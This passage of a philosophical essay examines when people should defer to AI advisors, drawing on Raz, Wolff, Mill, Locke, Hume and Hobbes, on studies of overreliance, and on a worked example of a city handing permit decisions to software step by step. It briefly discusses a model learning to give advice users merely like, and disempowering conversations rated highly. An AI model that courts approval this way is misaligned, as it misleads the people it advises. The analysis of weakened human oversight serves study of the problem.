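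The hospital could at least find out whether anybody was reading by planting errors. Suppose an administrator slips three bad recommendations into the list each year. A committee that opens no attachments will probably miss all three, while one that catches half of such errors will miss all three only one time in eight. Three errors are too few for finer distinctions, because a committee that catches a fifth of such errors would still miss all three about half the time. Somebody also has to invent plausible errors and remove any that the committee approves, and members who know about the planted errors may start to distrust good recommendations.

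Having the AI explain its recommendations is the most often proposed remedy, and it has the least encouraging results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear sign across the experiments they reviewed that explanations improved the combined result of human and AI. People seem to take an explanation partly as a sign of competence, but a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation too.

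Explanations can help if they make the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave people mazes and an AI's suggestion for the right exit. For hard mazes, an explanation that let people verify the route quickly, such as a highlighted path, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Nobody knows how to make it that easy to check whether a ranking of 35 funding requests makes the best use of 55 million dollars, so an explanation of that ranking is more likely to persuade the committee than to help it check.

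### Checking the arrangement instead of each decision

A person who reviews one case at a time cannot see some failures, however careful she is. Sánchez describes a model that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors could see when an alert plainly didn't fit the patient in front of them, but routine use hadn't revealed how poor the model was overall. To find that out, outside researchers had to collect thousands of cases and compare patients who developed sepsis with patients who didn't. In pairs with one patient of each kind, the model gave the higher score to the one who developed sepsis only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

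Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. This would cost money and delay useful systems along with bad ones, and an agency determined to buy an algorithm could produce a study that favors it. But the requirement would stop agencies from treating the presence of a human as proof that the human makes a difference.

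MASAI comes close to the evidence Green has in mind, because it tested radiologists and AI working together under the rules they would follow in practice, on the women they would screen. Most organizations can't run a trial of that size, but they can keep better records than the hospital does. The hospital's software could log which attachments each member opened before the vote and how often the committee changed the ranking, and its board could ask to see both records every year.

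## If the AI judges better, what is lost by deferring to it?

A person who reviews a very good advisor's recommendations can easily make the results worse. If she knows this, it may seem sensible to follow the recommendations without judging them. Philosophers of law and politics have long asked a similar question about when someone should obey a command instead of acting on her own judgment.

### Raz's account of authority

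The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). His answer centers on the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority over a person is normally legitimate if she is likely to act on her own reasons better by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. These are reasons she has regardless of anyone's orders, such as a driver's reason to avoid hitting other cars or a patient's reason to get well.

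According to Raz's pre-emption thesis, a person who accepts a directive as binding lets it replace some of her other reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board has already weighed the arguments for and against the toys, so a member who enjoys them shouldn't reopen the question on every visit. But the rule replaces only the reasons the board was supposed to consider, so she could still throw an inflatable toy to someone who was drowning.

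Raz adds two conditions. First, a better judge gains no authority over matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Second, the person who obeys must be able to know that the authority meets the conditions, since otherwise her obedience is haphazard.

Suppose a woman asks an AI advisor how much blood thinner to take, and whether she should give up accountancy to become a teacher.

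| Raz's condition | Dose of a blood thinner | Leaving accountancy to teach |
|---|---|---|
| She acts on her own reasons better by following the AI | Very likely, if it has learned from many similar patients | Possibly on pay and job openings, less clearly on what would make her life worthwhile |
| Acting on those reasons well matters more than deciding herself | Usually | Probably not |
| She can know that the AI does better | Yes, from trials and her own blood tests | Only in part |

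Even the right dose of a drug can depend on how the patient wants to live. A blood thinner lowers the risk of a stroke but makes bleeding more dangerous. A rock climber might prefer a lower dose, accepting a slightly higher risk of stroke so that a fall is less likely to kill her. Raz held that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the person being directed. An AI that had no information about her climbing would therefore have a weak claim to set her dose, however well it chose doses for the average patient.

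Whether the woman should follow the AI's career advice depends largely on how important it is that she decides for herself, and Raz provides no way to measure this. Many people would rather make their own choice if following the AI raised their chance of being content in five years from 60 to 65 percent, but many would follow it if the chance rose from 10 to 90 percent. Placani argues that people may be unable to compare the value of acting on good reasons with the value of deciding for themselves. If so, in cases between these extremes, the woman might be unable to know whether the AI meets Raz's conditions.

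### The case for deference

The argument for deferring to the AI on a given question has three premises:

- The AI answers the question more reliably than she does.
- She can know that it does.
- Reliability is what matters in answering it.

If all three are true, she has good reason to follow the AI, but she might still give her own view some weight. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) favors a total evidence view, on which a person treats the AI's output as one strong piece of evidence among others. Lange rejects the view, similar to Raz's pre-emption thesis, that the output of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace a person's own reasons.

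A simple calculation shows what is at stake between these positions. Suppose the AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $a$, the woman does so with probability $c$, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

$$\frac{a(1-c)}{a(1-c)+(1-a)c}$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $c = 0.8$, the chance that the AI is right is about 83 percent, so she should normally defer to the AI. But suppose she remembers taking yesterday's pill twice, information the AI doesn't have, and is now 99 percent sure that today's dose should be lower. The chance that the AI is right then falls to 16 percent. In general, she should overrule it only when $c$ is greater than $a$.

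The total evidence view lets her act on her own judgment in the rare cases when she knows better than the AI. It also keeps her thinking about the question, which Lange expects to slow the loss of expertise. Raz's view could also allow for the extra pill, if considering it was never the AI's job. But Lange's view requires her to recognize when she knows better, which is difficult. People who used Shaw and Nave's chatbot became more confident even though it was wrong about half the time, so feeling certain is a poor guide. Lange admits that the view is demanding in practice.

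### Reliable on average

An AI can be very reliable on average but unreliable for a particular person. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI systems with tools such as MRI scanners. A radiologist can see when a patient breathes during a scan and knows that the image will be poor. AI systems also fail in partly predictable ways, for example on cases unlike their training data, but they often give the user no sign that hers is such a case. An AI that sets the right dose for 95 percent of patients could be wrong for most people with a particular rare combination of illnesses. A patient with that combination who knew only the average would trust the AI too much.

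John Stuart Mill had a similar worry about custom. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that customs suit "customary circumstances, and customary characters", but a person's circumstances or character may not be customary. An AI that has learned from thousands of accounts of career changes likewise gives its best advice for the usual case. Unlike a custom, it can question the woman at length about herself, so the objection weakens as the advisor learns more about its user. In Oberman's model, however, a long relationship also gives the advisor more opportunity to build reliance.

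It is less clear what it would mean for the AI to be right about her career. If she becomes a teacher and loves it, this may be partly because she chose the job and worked to make it succeed. Placani argues that people can't settle whether an authority helps them follow good reasons when it is vague what those reasons require. The AI could still predict her salary or working hours better than she can.

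### Questions nobody can check

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Raz's account to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. On its reading of Raz, people don't need to understand an authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its record independently, which becomes harder as the gap in ability grows.

Doctors can check an AI's choice of warfarin dose even if they don't understand how it chose. Blood tests show within days whether a dose of this common blood thinner is too high or too low, and researchers can compare thousands of patients. But the woman who becomes a teacher will never find out how her life as an accountant would have gone.

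Someone might trust an AI's career advice because it has been right about everything she could check. Whether she should depends on what else could explain that record. Suppose she considers two possibilities, that the AI is good at all kinds of questions or that it is good only at those with checkable answers. The record rules out an incompetent advisor, but both of these possibilities predict it equally well. If she thought them equally likely at first, she should still think so after 1,000 correct answers.

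An AI advisor could realistically judge well only on questions whose answers can be checked. Developers can train a model against known answers where these exist, but for open-ended advice they rely more on people's ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with signs of disempowerment. A model could therefore learn to calculate doses correctly but give career advice that people merely like. Some of the same abilities surely help with both, such as noticing a contradiction or remembering a relevant fact. A record of correct doses is therefore some evidence that the model's career advice is good, but much weaker evidence than it is that the next dose will be correct.

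Researchers could test part of that advice by randomly assigning undecided volunteers to receive the AI's recommendation or not, then comparing how satisfied the two groups were five years later. They would learn whether the recommendations made people more satisfied on average, but not whether the AI had given the right weight to satisfaction compared with, say, a duty to support one's parents.

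People already trust doctors without checking each decision. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that empirical verification, trust and the shared interests of doctor and patient make this reasonable, but that these are often missing when organizations exercise power through computer systems. Patients can also rely on other doctors and regulators to check decisions for them. If an AI judges better than all of those doctors and regulators, they are no more able than the patient to check its judgment on questions that a trial can't settle.

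She can also guard against a mistake without distrusting the AI. Placani distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. In an example Placani mentions from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes a very tall ladder is stable but still checks it before climbing, because a fall would be so bad. The woman can similarly believe her dose is correct and still ask a pharmacist to check it.

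Deference may also create its own justification, because Raz's thesis compares how well a person does by following the AI with how well she does without it. Suppose she decides well 85 percent of the time and the AI only 80 percent, but she follows it anyway to save effort. If lack of practice then lowers her rate to 75 percent, the AI meets Raz's test without having improved. She has also become worse at judging the AI's record. Lange lists self-reinforcing authority among the features of AI that make uncritical deference more dangerous.

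### A duty to decide for oneself

Even if an AI is more reliable than a person and she knows it, she may have other reasons to decide for herself. Wolff (1970) gave an especially strict one in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, arguing that people have a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which means making the final decision about what to do. An authority claims obedience simply because it has given a command, and a person who obeys for that reason has let someone else decide. Wolff concluded that no state can have legitimate authority over autonomous people. He thought that people who put themselves in a doctor's hands also give up some autonomy, though only over their health.

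Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that Wolff separated authority from persuasion. A person is still making up her own mind if she follows the AI because its arguments convince her, but not if she reads only its recommendation.

Vallicella, in *Notes on Anarchism II*, objects that by this reasoning, wise parents would be wronging a teenager by ordering her to do something for her own good, and she would be doing wrong if she obeyed because they are her parents. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets Wolff's argument against Raz's reply that someone who has good grounds to think she will do better by following an authority uses her reason when she follows it. Raz seems right about the blood thinner, where a duty to work out the dose herself would be absurd. Wolff's argument is more persuasive about the career, because she will have to live with the choice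 and give her family a better explanation than that the AI recommended it.

### Knowing better without a right to command

In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) sets out a different objection, from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Suppose Darwall would prepare for retirement better if he followed a financial expert's directives. The normal justification thesis seems to imply that she has authority over him, yet she can only advise him and has no right to his obedience. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall argues that the benefit of following her is a reason "of the wrong kind" for authority.

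Raz agreed that the adviser has no authority over what Darwall does, but denied that his own thesis implies otherwise. Once she has named the best fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as much as she does about which fund is best, so treating her advice as an order adds nothing. Some directives do add something, because they change what people ought to do. For example, a law that drivers must keep to the right gives everyone a reason to do so.

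On Raz's own view, then, most AI advisors would be authorities only on what to believe. The collision-avoidance system in airliners is an exception, because a pilot should climb partly because the system has told the other crew to descend. If the woman ignores the AI's recommended dose, she may be making a mistake, but she isn't disobeying anyone. (David Estlund calls a similar inference about political power, from knowing better to being in charge, the "expert/boss fallacy".)

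Institutions can turn advice into something close to a command. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. It screens the patient's medication purchases, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. A doctor who prescribes more than the system advises may be labeled an overprescriber and risk losing her license. So even if she knows the painkillers were for a pet, she may have good reason to refuse the prescription.

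Darwall's objection is a good reason not to let an employer or a government use an AI's greater knowledge as enough justification for punishing people who ignore it. But it gives the woman no reason to ignore the AI, since she can follow advice without owing anyone obedience.

### Judgment as a muscle

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only when they make choices, and that these powers, like muscles, grow only with use. Someone who follows a custom because it is the custom gets no practice in recognizing or wanting what is best. By the same argument, a woman who voluntarily lets an AI choose her career, apartment and friends might get a good choice each time and still become a worse judge of how to live.

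The studies of endoscopists and programmers give this claim only mixed support. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students taught by an AI tutor learned more in less time than classmates taught with active-learning methods. The designers made sure that students completed the steps of reasoning themselves. So an AI can also give people practice if it leaves the right part of the task to them.

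Mill's argument also gives no reason to practice every kind of decision. The woman has little use for skill in dosing blood thinners, but many of her later decisions will require knowing what she wants from life, including ones where no AI is available or where she has to tell an AI what to aim for.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes further, arguing that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do about nearly everything. People would have to choose between following it and accepting worse lives. In one example, a self-driving car built to prevent harm refuses to drive someone to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the life of someone it considers unable to manage it themselves.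 The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years.

The claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is hard to accept in general, because people often give up small amounts of it for good reasons. A patient under anesthetic makes no decisions for several hours and doesn't regret it. The comparison with conservatorship also fits only some cases, because a court imposes a conservatorship and the person can't leave, whereas somebody who dislikes an AI's advice can usually ignore it. The car that won't move is a better comparison, because its owner can no longer make the decision. Krook expects institutions to work the same way, resisting human decisions once machines make better ones.

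### Deferring by one's own choice

Many philosophers would say that a person can follow someone else's judgment and still govern her own life. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. For Frankfurt, Gerald Dworkin and others, a person acts autonomously when she endorses the motives she acts on. A patient may want to take whatever dose an AI recommends and, on reflection, be glad that she wants this. On this view she acts autonomously, as does a driver who follows a map to a town she has chosen.

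4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes the philosopher Joel Anderson's view that patients can stay autonomous while relying on doctors or relatives to help them decide, as long as the decision still feels like their own. Talking it over may even help them understand what they value. This seems to fit how people make difficult choices, and an AI could help in the same way.

Doctors and maps are good evidence that deference can be harmless, but each covers a limited subject. A person may follow her doctor on medicine, her map on routes and her accountant on taxes, and still decide for herself how much health, travel and money matter in her life. If one AI advises her on all of these, it can also influence how she weighs them against each other. People's comfort with doctors is therefore better evidence for deferring on particular questions than for a general habit of deferring.

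Endorsement can also be unreliable, because the advisor may have helped produce it. Krook recalls that slaveholders in the American South defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that they sang most when they were most unhappy. The comparison is extreme, because people who use AI advisors are free to stop, but apparent contentment still doesn't show that a person's situation is acceptable.

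Buijsman and colleagues therefore add a historical condition. A person's values can change without ceasing to be hers, but she must be able to notice the change, since otherwise she can't ask whether it fits who she is. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI that favored one side. The posts leaned toward that side, and so did the opinions people gave afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't.

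This was one topic and one session, so it is weak evidence about deeply held values. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that small changes could accumulate over years of use. They think losing values this way would be harder to repair than losing a skill. A person can sometimes recover a skill by working without the AI, but someone whose values have changed may not want the old ones back.

A person's deference to an AI probably stops being her own choice when she can no longer find out how it has changed her, or can't act on what she finds. A woman who wants an AI's advice about teaching could first write down what she wants from work, then compare the list with her views a year later. If she now cares much more about salary, she may have learned something about herself or may have absorbed the AI's priorities. She can't tell which from the list, but without it she might not notice the change.

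### Moral deskilling

Mill included moral preference among the powers that need exercise. Shannon Vallor developed a modern version of this idea in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), arguing that people acquire moral skills through repeated practice, as machinists acquire theirs, and that technology can remove the occasions for practice. Her examples include military robots, digital media and robots that care for the sick or elderly. Someone who looks after an aging parent practices being patient and noticing what another person needs. Someone who leaves all the caring to a robot may never develop these abilities.

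Vallor also thought technology could improve moral skills. A robot that only lifted the parent out of bed might leave the daughter less exhausted and better able to pay attention. An AI advisor could likewise ask a manager which employees a decision would hurt before giving its own view.

A hospital committee that approves its advisor's ranking without reading it may be losing a moral skill as well as a technical one. When the members argued about the leaking roof and the scanner, they had to consider what they owed to different groups of patients and defend their answer to colleagues who disagreed. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* makes the related point that handing a process to AI can affect a person's development as well as her skill. This effect would matter most for new members who had never seen the committee argue.

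The concern that deferring to AI weakens people's moral judgment so far rests mostly on argument. Researchers have no agreed measure of good moral judgment, so even a large decline would be hard to detect. People also get plenty of moral practice in ordinary life without AI. The risk is probably greater for decisions that people used to make mainly at work, such as setting priorities for a hospital.

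### Is a lost skill a lost power?

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) treats unaided skill as what makes human control meaningful. It objects that laws such as the EU's AI Act require a human overseer without specifying how competent that person must be without AI. It recommends that defense and aerospace organizations regularly have people work without AI, measure their performance, and use it to assess readiness alongside the condition of the equipment.

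Buijsman and colleagues worry much less about losing some skills than about losing control over one's own values or the ability to make decisions. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she and her AI together produce better software than she used to. She is less independent in one task but better able to achieve what she wanted the software for.

The disagreement is partly about what power means. Suppose a programmer could once complete 6 out of 10 projects by herself. With AI she completes 9, but after several years she could complete only 3 without it. She can achieve more than before, but the amount she could achieve if she lost the AI has halved. Oberman's model measures something close to this second amount.

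The fall from 6 to 3 matters less the more easily she could replace the AI. She is fairly safe if she can choose among several competing systems and can tell when one of them has done bad work. If she asks a second AI to check the work, she still has to judge whether to believe the second AI. If the systems disagree about what a program should do, she also needs her own view of what the program is for.

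Organizations can protect these abilities by changing what they ask the AI to do. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people a task of their own instead of having them correct the AI. In a breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist and an AI examined each mammogram independently, and a woman went on to further tests if either suspected cancer. The radiologist read the mammograms as usual, and screening became more sensitive and more efficient. A follow-up paper by the same authors, *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), argues that the AI's role remains crucial even when the system shows users how uncertain it is.

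The woman who is thinking of teaching could similarly ask the AI what teachers earn and how many leave within five years, and then have it argue against whichever option she prefers, without ever asking it what to do. If the AI is the better judge of her future, she gives up some chance of a good outcome by deciding for herself. If she decided about the blood thinner this way, she would run a medical risk to practice a skill she doesn't need.

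## Can people consent to a transfer that happens in small steps?

A person who chooses to follow an AI's advice on a question may still be governing her own life. But if an AI comes to control decisions in general, people may want to know what gives it the right. One old answer is that authority is legitimate when the people under it have agreed to it. Consent does change what is permissible in other settings, such as surgery, where cutting a patient open without it is assault. But someone who comes to rely on an AI over several years makes hundreds of small choices to ask for its advice and follow it, and may never choose to give it control over her decisions in general.

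### What valid consent requires

Medicine has the most developed rules for consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent must be informed and voluntary, and she must be competent to make the decision. Someone who joins a medical study can also withdraw from it.

To consent, people have to understand the information they are given. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, note that people in clinical research often understand the risks poorly, and that on the standard view their consent is therefore invalid. Users of an AI advisor may not know what they are using it for. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, collected 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to AI assistants between December 2022 and August 2026. An AI model sorted the personal requests into eight roles for the assistant. In four roles the assistant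 judged, decided or wrote for users, and in the other four it helped them do so themselves, for example by listing options.

Before seeing the results, the participants ranked the roles by how often they used each. Only 12 of the 52 put their most-used role first, and guessing would have produced six or seven. They ranked having the AI decide for them fourth, but it was the most common role. Some of the mismatch may come from sorting errors, since the model's labels matched those of human experts on only about 70 percent of a test set. But the participants mostly erred in the same direction, underestimating how much they left to the AI.

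People may also fail to notice that an AI has changed their minds. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries often influenced participants who had marked them as unhelpful. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that even an informed decision can't count as consent if it wasn't truly the person's own. Taken literally, this would invalidate a great many decisions, because friends and advertisers also influence people without their noticing. Such influence is more worrying when it comes from an advisor and affects the decision to keep using that advisor.

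An adult's competence to consent is rarely in doubt when they start using AI, but long use might affect it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* describes "preference inversion", in which a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided, and denies or discounts the loss. An accountant who knows she has forgotten long division doesn't meet the definition. Someone who does meet it can still understand and answer questions, so a doctor would probably call them competent. But their satisfaction is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for them, because they can no longer try the alternative. Preference inversion is a theory, and people who leave decisions to AI may just like doing so. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found for disempowering conversations could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

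The right to withdraw from research has grown stronger. *The evolution of withdrawal* points out that under the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, a participant could end an experiment only if continuing seemed impossible to him. The later Declaration of Helsinki, quoted in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, lets him leave at any time without reprisal.

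Someone who uses an AI advisor can usually leave as freely as a patient can leave a drug trial, by closing an account. But *Consent as a compositional act* observes that revoking consent stops what would have come next without undoing what has already happened. A patient who leaves a trial can normally go back to ordinary treatment, while a company that cancels its advisor after ten years may have nobody left who remembers how to do the work without it.

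### Locke's traveler and Hume's sleeping passenger

Nobody asks users whether they agree to depend on AI, so anyone who claims they have agreed must rely on tacit consent, which people give by their conduct. John Locke gave the classic account in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can subject them to a government, but he also held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways has tacitly consented to obey its laws.

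Locke put narrow limits on tacit consent. It lasts only as long as the person enjoys the benefit, so a landowner who sells his land is free to join another country. It also never makes anyone a permanent member of a society, which takes an express promise. By analogy, someone who uses an AI advisor accepts its terms while she uses it, as a hotel guest accepts the house rules, but she gives the advisor no lasting authority.

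Software often asks for express consent, and people often give it carelessly. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss an AI tool's permission requests, and only three read the requests carefully. Locke thought an express promise to join a society binds a person for good, so such a promise would have to be far more deliberate than a click.

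The philosopher David Hume, in *Essays, Moral, Political and Literary*, objected that staying in a country shows consent only if a person believes he has a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can't freely leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, because he would drown if he jumped.

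Most people who use AI advisors today started doing so knowingly. They remember working without one, and many could do it again. Hume's comparison to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep would better fit someone who starts a job in 2040 at an office where nobody has ever worked without AI.

Hume also described a drift much like the one at the hospital. He thought early chieftains had no general authority and gave orders only in particular emergencies. Their orders proved useful and became more frequent, until people obeyed out of habit. Locke described something similar among early peoples who trusted one man to rule them and set no limits on his power. Later rulers used that power for their own benefit, and people had to find ways to restrain them.

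Hume called consent the best foundation for authority, but a very rare one. He still thought people should obey governments that lacked it, mainly because society couldn't survive without government. This argument doesn't yet apply to AI advisors, since society managed without them until recently. If hospitals and governments come to depend on them completely, however, Hume's argument will begin to apply, and the gradual transfer of decisions will have helped create the dependence that justifies the transfer.

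### When rivals use it too

Suppose an accountant's competitors all use an AI advisor that lets them charge half as much. Nobody threatens her, but she will lose most of her clients if she doesn't use one too. One person in the study by Cheng and colleagues similarly called AI use "kind of unavoidable" at work.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can consent voluntarily when they have no decent alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial, so his consent may seem involuntary. But a rich patient who will die unless she takes a very unpleasant drug has no decent alternative either, and her doctors do nothing wrong by giving it to her. Some philosophers therefore hold that consent is insufficiently voluntary only when the offer unfairly removes a person's options, as a robber's threat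 does.

On that view, the accountant's consent is valid if the AI company simply sells her a useful product. Her consent would be more doubtful if the company had first bought and closed the services she could have used instead. Either way, her continued use is poor evidence that she approves of depending on the advisor. Of the 52 people whose messages Cheng and colleagues collected, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and four said they used it less than they would like.

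A poor man's decision to join a drug trial would be more voluntary if the researchers gave him the drug whether or not he joined. A government office could apply the same idea by keeping a human official available to anyone who asked. The office would then have better grounds for saying that the people who used its AI had chosen to.

### The problem of the sum

When the accountant gives in, she adds to the pressure on the next accountant. The economist Alfred Kahn analyzed this kind of problem in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966). Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example. In the 1950s, only a passenger railway reached Ithaca, New York, reliably in all weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line earned too little and closed in 1959, to the dismay of its commuters.

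Each traveler had decided how to make one trip, assuming that the train would still be there for the next. Nobody had asked them whether to keep the line. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers' separate choices lead the market to one large decision, those consumers wouldn't necessarily have voted for it.

Whether people would have paid to keep a service they lost gradually depends on the case. Kahn suggested asking how much each person would have pledged every year to keep a railway line open. If the pledges came to more than people spent on tickets, ticket sales understated what the line was worth to them. Closing it could still have been right if the pledges wouldn't have covered its costs. Likewise, someone who asks an AI about a rash probably expects to be able to see a doctor later. If human doctors became scarce, she would have a complaint only if she and others had been willing to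 pay enough to keep them.

### A city that votes ten times

The same thing can happen when people vote. Suppose a city has 20 permit examiners, and residents vote each year on whether to let software decide another tenth of the city's permits. Two examiners leave after each yes vote. After ten yes votes, the software decides every permit and no examiners are left, but residents never voted on whether it should decide them all.

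A third of the residents are homeowners, a third are shopkeepers and a third organize street events. The proposals deal with the groups in turn, each covering permits that only one group needs. Members of that group can no longer argue their case with an examiner, and on balance each is $30 a year worse off. Everyone else pays lower taxes and is $10 a year better off, so every proposal passes by two to one.

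The table shows the running total for a member of each group. It also shows how long the city would need to get back to 20 examiners if each examiner could train one recruit a year and if recruits could train others the year after.

| Proposals passed | Homeowner | Shopkeeper | Event organizer | Examiners left | Years to get back to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$30 | +$10 | +$10 | 18 | 1 |
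| 3 | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 | 14 | 1 |
| 6 | −$20 | −$20 | −$20 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | −$30 | −$30 | −$30 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | −$60 | −$20 | −$20 | 0 | Nobody left to train recruits |

All three groups would have rejected the whole plan in a single vote, yet they approved it in ten parts. Nobody deceived them, and each person voted in her own interest. Foreseeing the outcome wouldn't be enough to prevent it, because a shopkeeper gains from each proposal about homeowners whatever happens to the other proposals. The groups would have to agree in advance to vote all the proposals down.

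Small steps don't always have this result. If every step had made everyone better off, the whole plan would have done so too, because its effect is the sum of the steps' effects. Someone who objects to a gradual transfer therefore has to identify what people left out when they judged each step. The travelers to Ithaca left out the effect of their trips on the railway's survival, and each majority in the city left out the minority's losses. The voters may also have overlooked that the tenth proposal, which looks like the other nine on the ballot, removes the city's last means of training new examiners.

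Small steps can also be a sensible way to decide. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) lists small steps and delegation among the strategies people use to make fewer mistakes or avoid the burden of working out every case. Choosing such a strategy is itself a decision, and the city never made it. Its residents could have voted at the start on whether software should eventually decide all permits, and again halfway through, when they knew how well it worked. They could also have required the city to keep at least four examiners, enough to rebuild the staff to 20 in three years.

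### Permanent grants

A single vote on the whole plan would solve the problem of people consenting to each step but not to the total, but the voters might also want to make the arrangement permanent. Thomas Hobbes thought people could do this. In *Leviathan* (1651), each person agrees with all the others to authorize a sovereign and to treat the sovereign's acts as her own. The sovereign makes them no promise, so it can't break one, and they can't withdraw without its permission. Hobbes thought a power people could revoke wouldn't keep the peace. He also held that agreements made out of fear can bind, so on his view the accountant couldn't escape hers by saying she feared her competitors.

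Even for Hobbes, subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and they always keep the right to defend their own lives. His argument also assumes that the alternative is something like civil war, so it would support a permanent grant of authority to AI only if no revocable arrangement could keep the peace. Decisions about building permits do not meet that condition.

Mill took nearly the opposite view in *On Liberty*, using the example of a man who sells himself into slavery. Others should normally respect a man's choices out of respect for his liberty. But by selling himself he gives up all future use of that liberty, so the reason no longer applies. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, can't require that he be "free not to be free". Locke had also denied that anyone could enslave himself by consent, but for a different reason. He argued that nobody has the right to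 destroy his own life, so nobody can give that right to a master.

Modern practice is partly consistent with their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that citizens let representatives make many decisions but can't sign away their right to vote, and suggests that people may likewise be unable to give up the right to leave a clinical trial.

Mill's argument has less force against permanently giving up one kind of decision. A man who donates a kidney can't get it back, but he still runs his own life. Someone who permanently let an AI invest her pension would also keep most of her liberty. If she then permanently handed over decisions about her work, her home and her medical care, one at a time, she could end up close to the position of Mill's slave without ever having agreed to give up so much at once.

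### Ulysses and the mast

The case for an irrevocable grant is strongest when a person expects to lose her judgment. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. When he does ask, they tighten the ropes, respecting the decision he made when he could think clearly.

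People sometimes bind themselves in advance in medicine. A patient with bipolar disorder may sign a directive asking doctors to treat her during her next episode even if she refuses then. Similarly, a gambler could let an AI control her savings for a year and ignore her requests to cancel. A city could let software decide on permits until after an election, so that politicians couldn't do favors for donors.

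Ulysses gave up control only temporarily. His crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and untied him once the ship was out of earshot. To justify being tied up for life, he would have needed to be sure that he would never again judge as well as he did that morning, and that the crew would stay loyal. Voters who gave an AI permanent power would be in a worse position, because later voters would probably know more about the AI than they did.

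They would also be binding other people. Jon Elster, whose *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the story a standard example of self-binding, later stressed that constitutions often bind people other than those who write them.

### People not yet born

Suppose 5 percent of the city's voters die or move away each year and newcomers replace them. Ten years after the first vote, about 40 percent of the electorate will have had no part in it. After 50 years, the figure will be more than 90 percent.

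Locke thought that a father's promises could not bind his children, who as adults would be as free as he was, though the father could attach conditions to the land he left them. Hume answered that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so a government can be stable only if newcomers accept most of the institutions they find.

Hume's point makes it hard to condemn an institution just because later generations never agreed to it. By that standard, every constitution and public debt would be illegitimate. Later generations have a better complaint if they can't change what they inherit, whereas a constitution they can amend leaves them that power. The children of the permit city would still have the legal right to take decisions back from the software, but without examiners to make those decisions, they would be much like Locke's heir, who can refuse the conditions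 only by giving up the land.

The views differ most over permanent transfers:

| View | Years of continued use | An explicit grant that voters can end | A permanent, general grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Binds users only while they use the advisor | Justified | Can't create absolute power or bind children |
| Hume | Rarely shows consent, though habit and need can still create authority | Justified, on the best foundation | Depends on whether society needs it, more than on consent |
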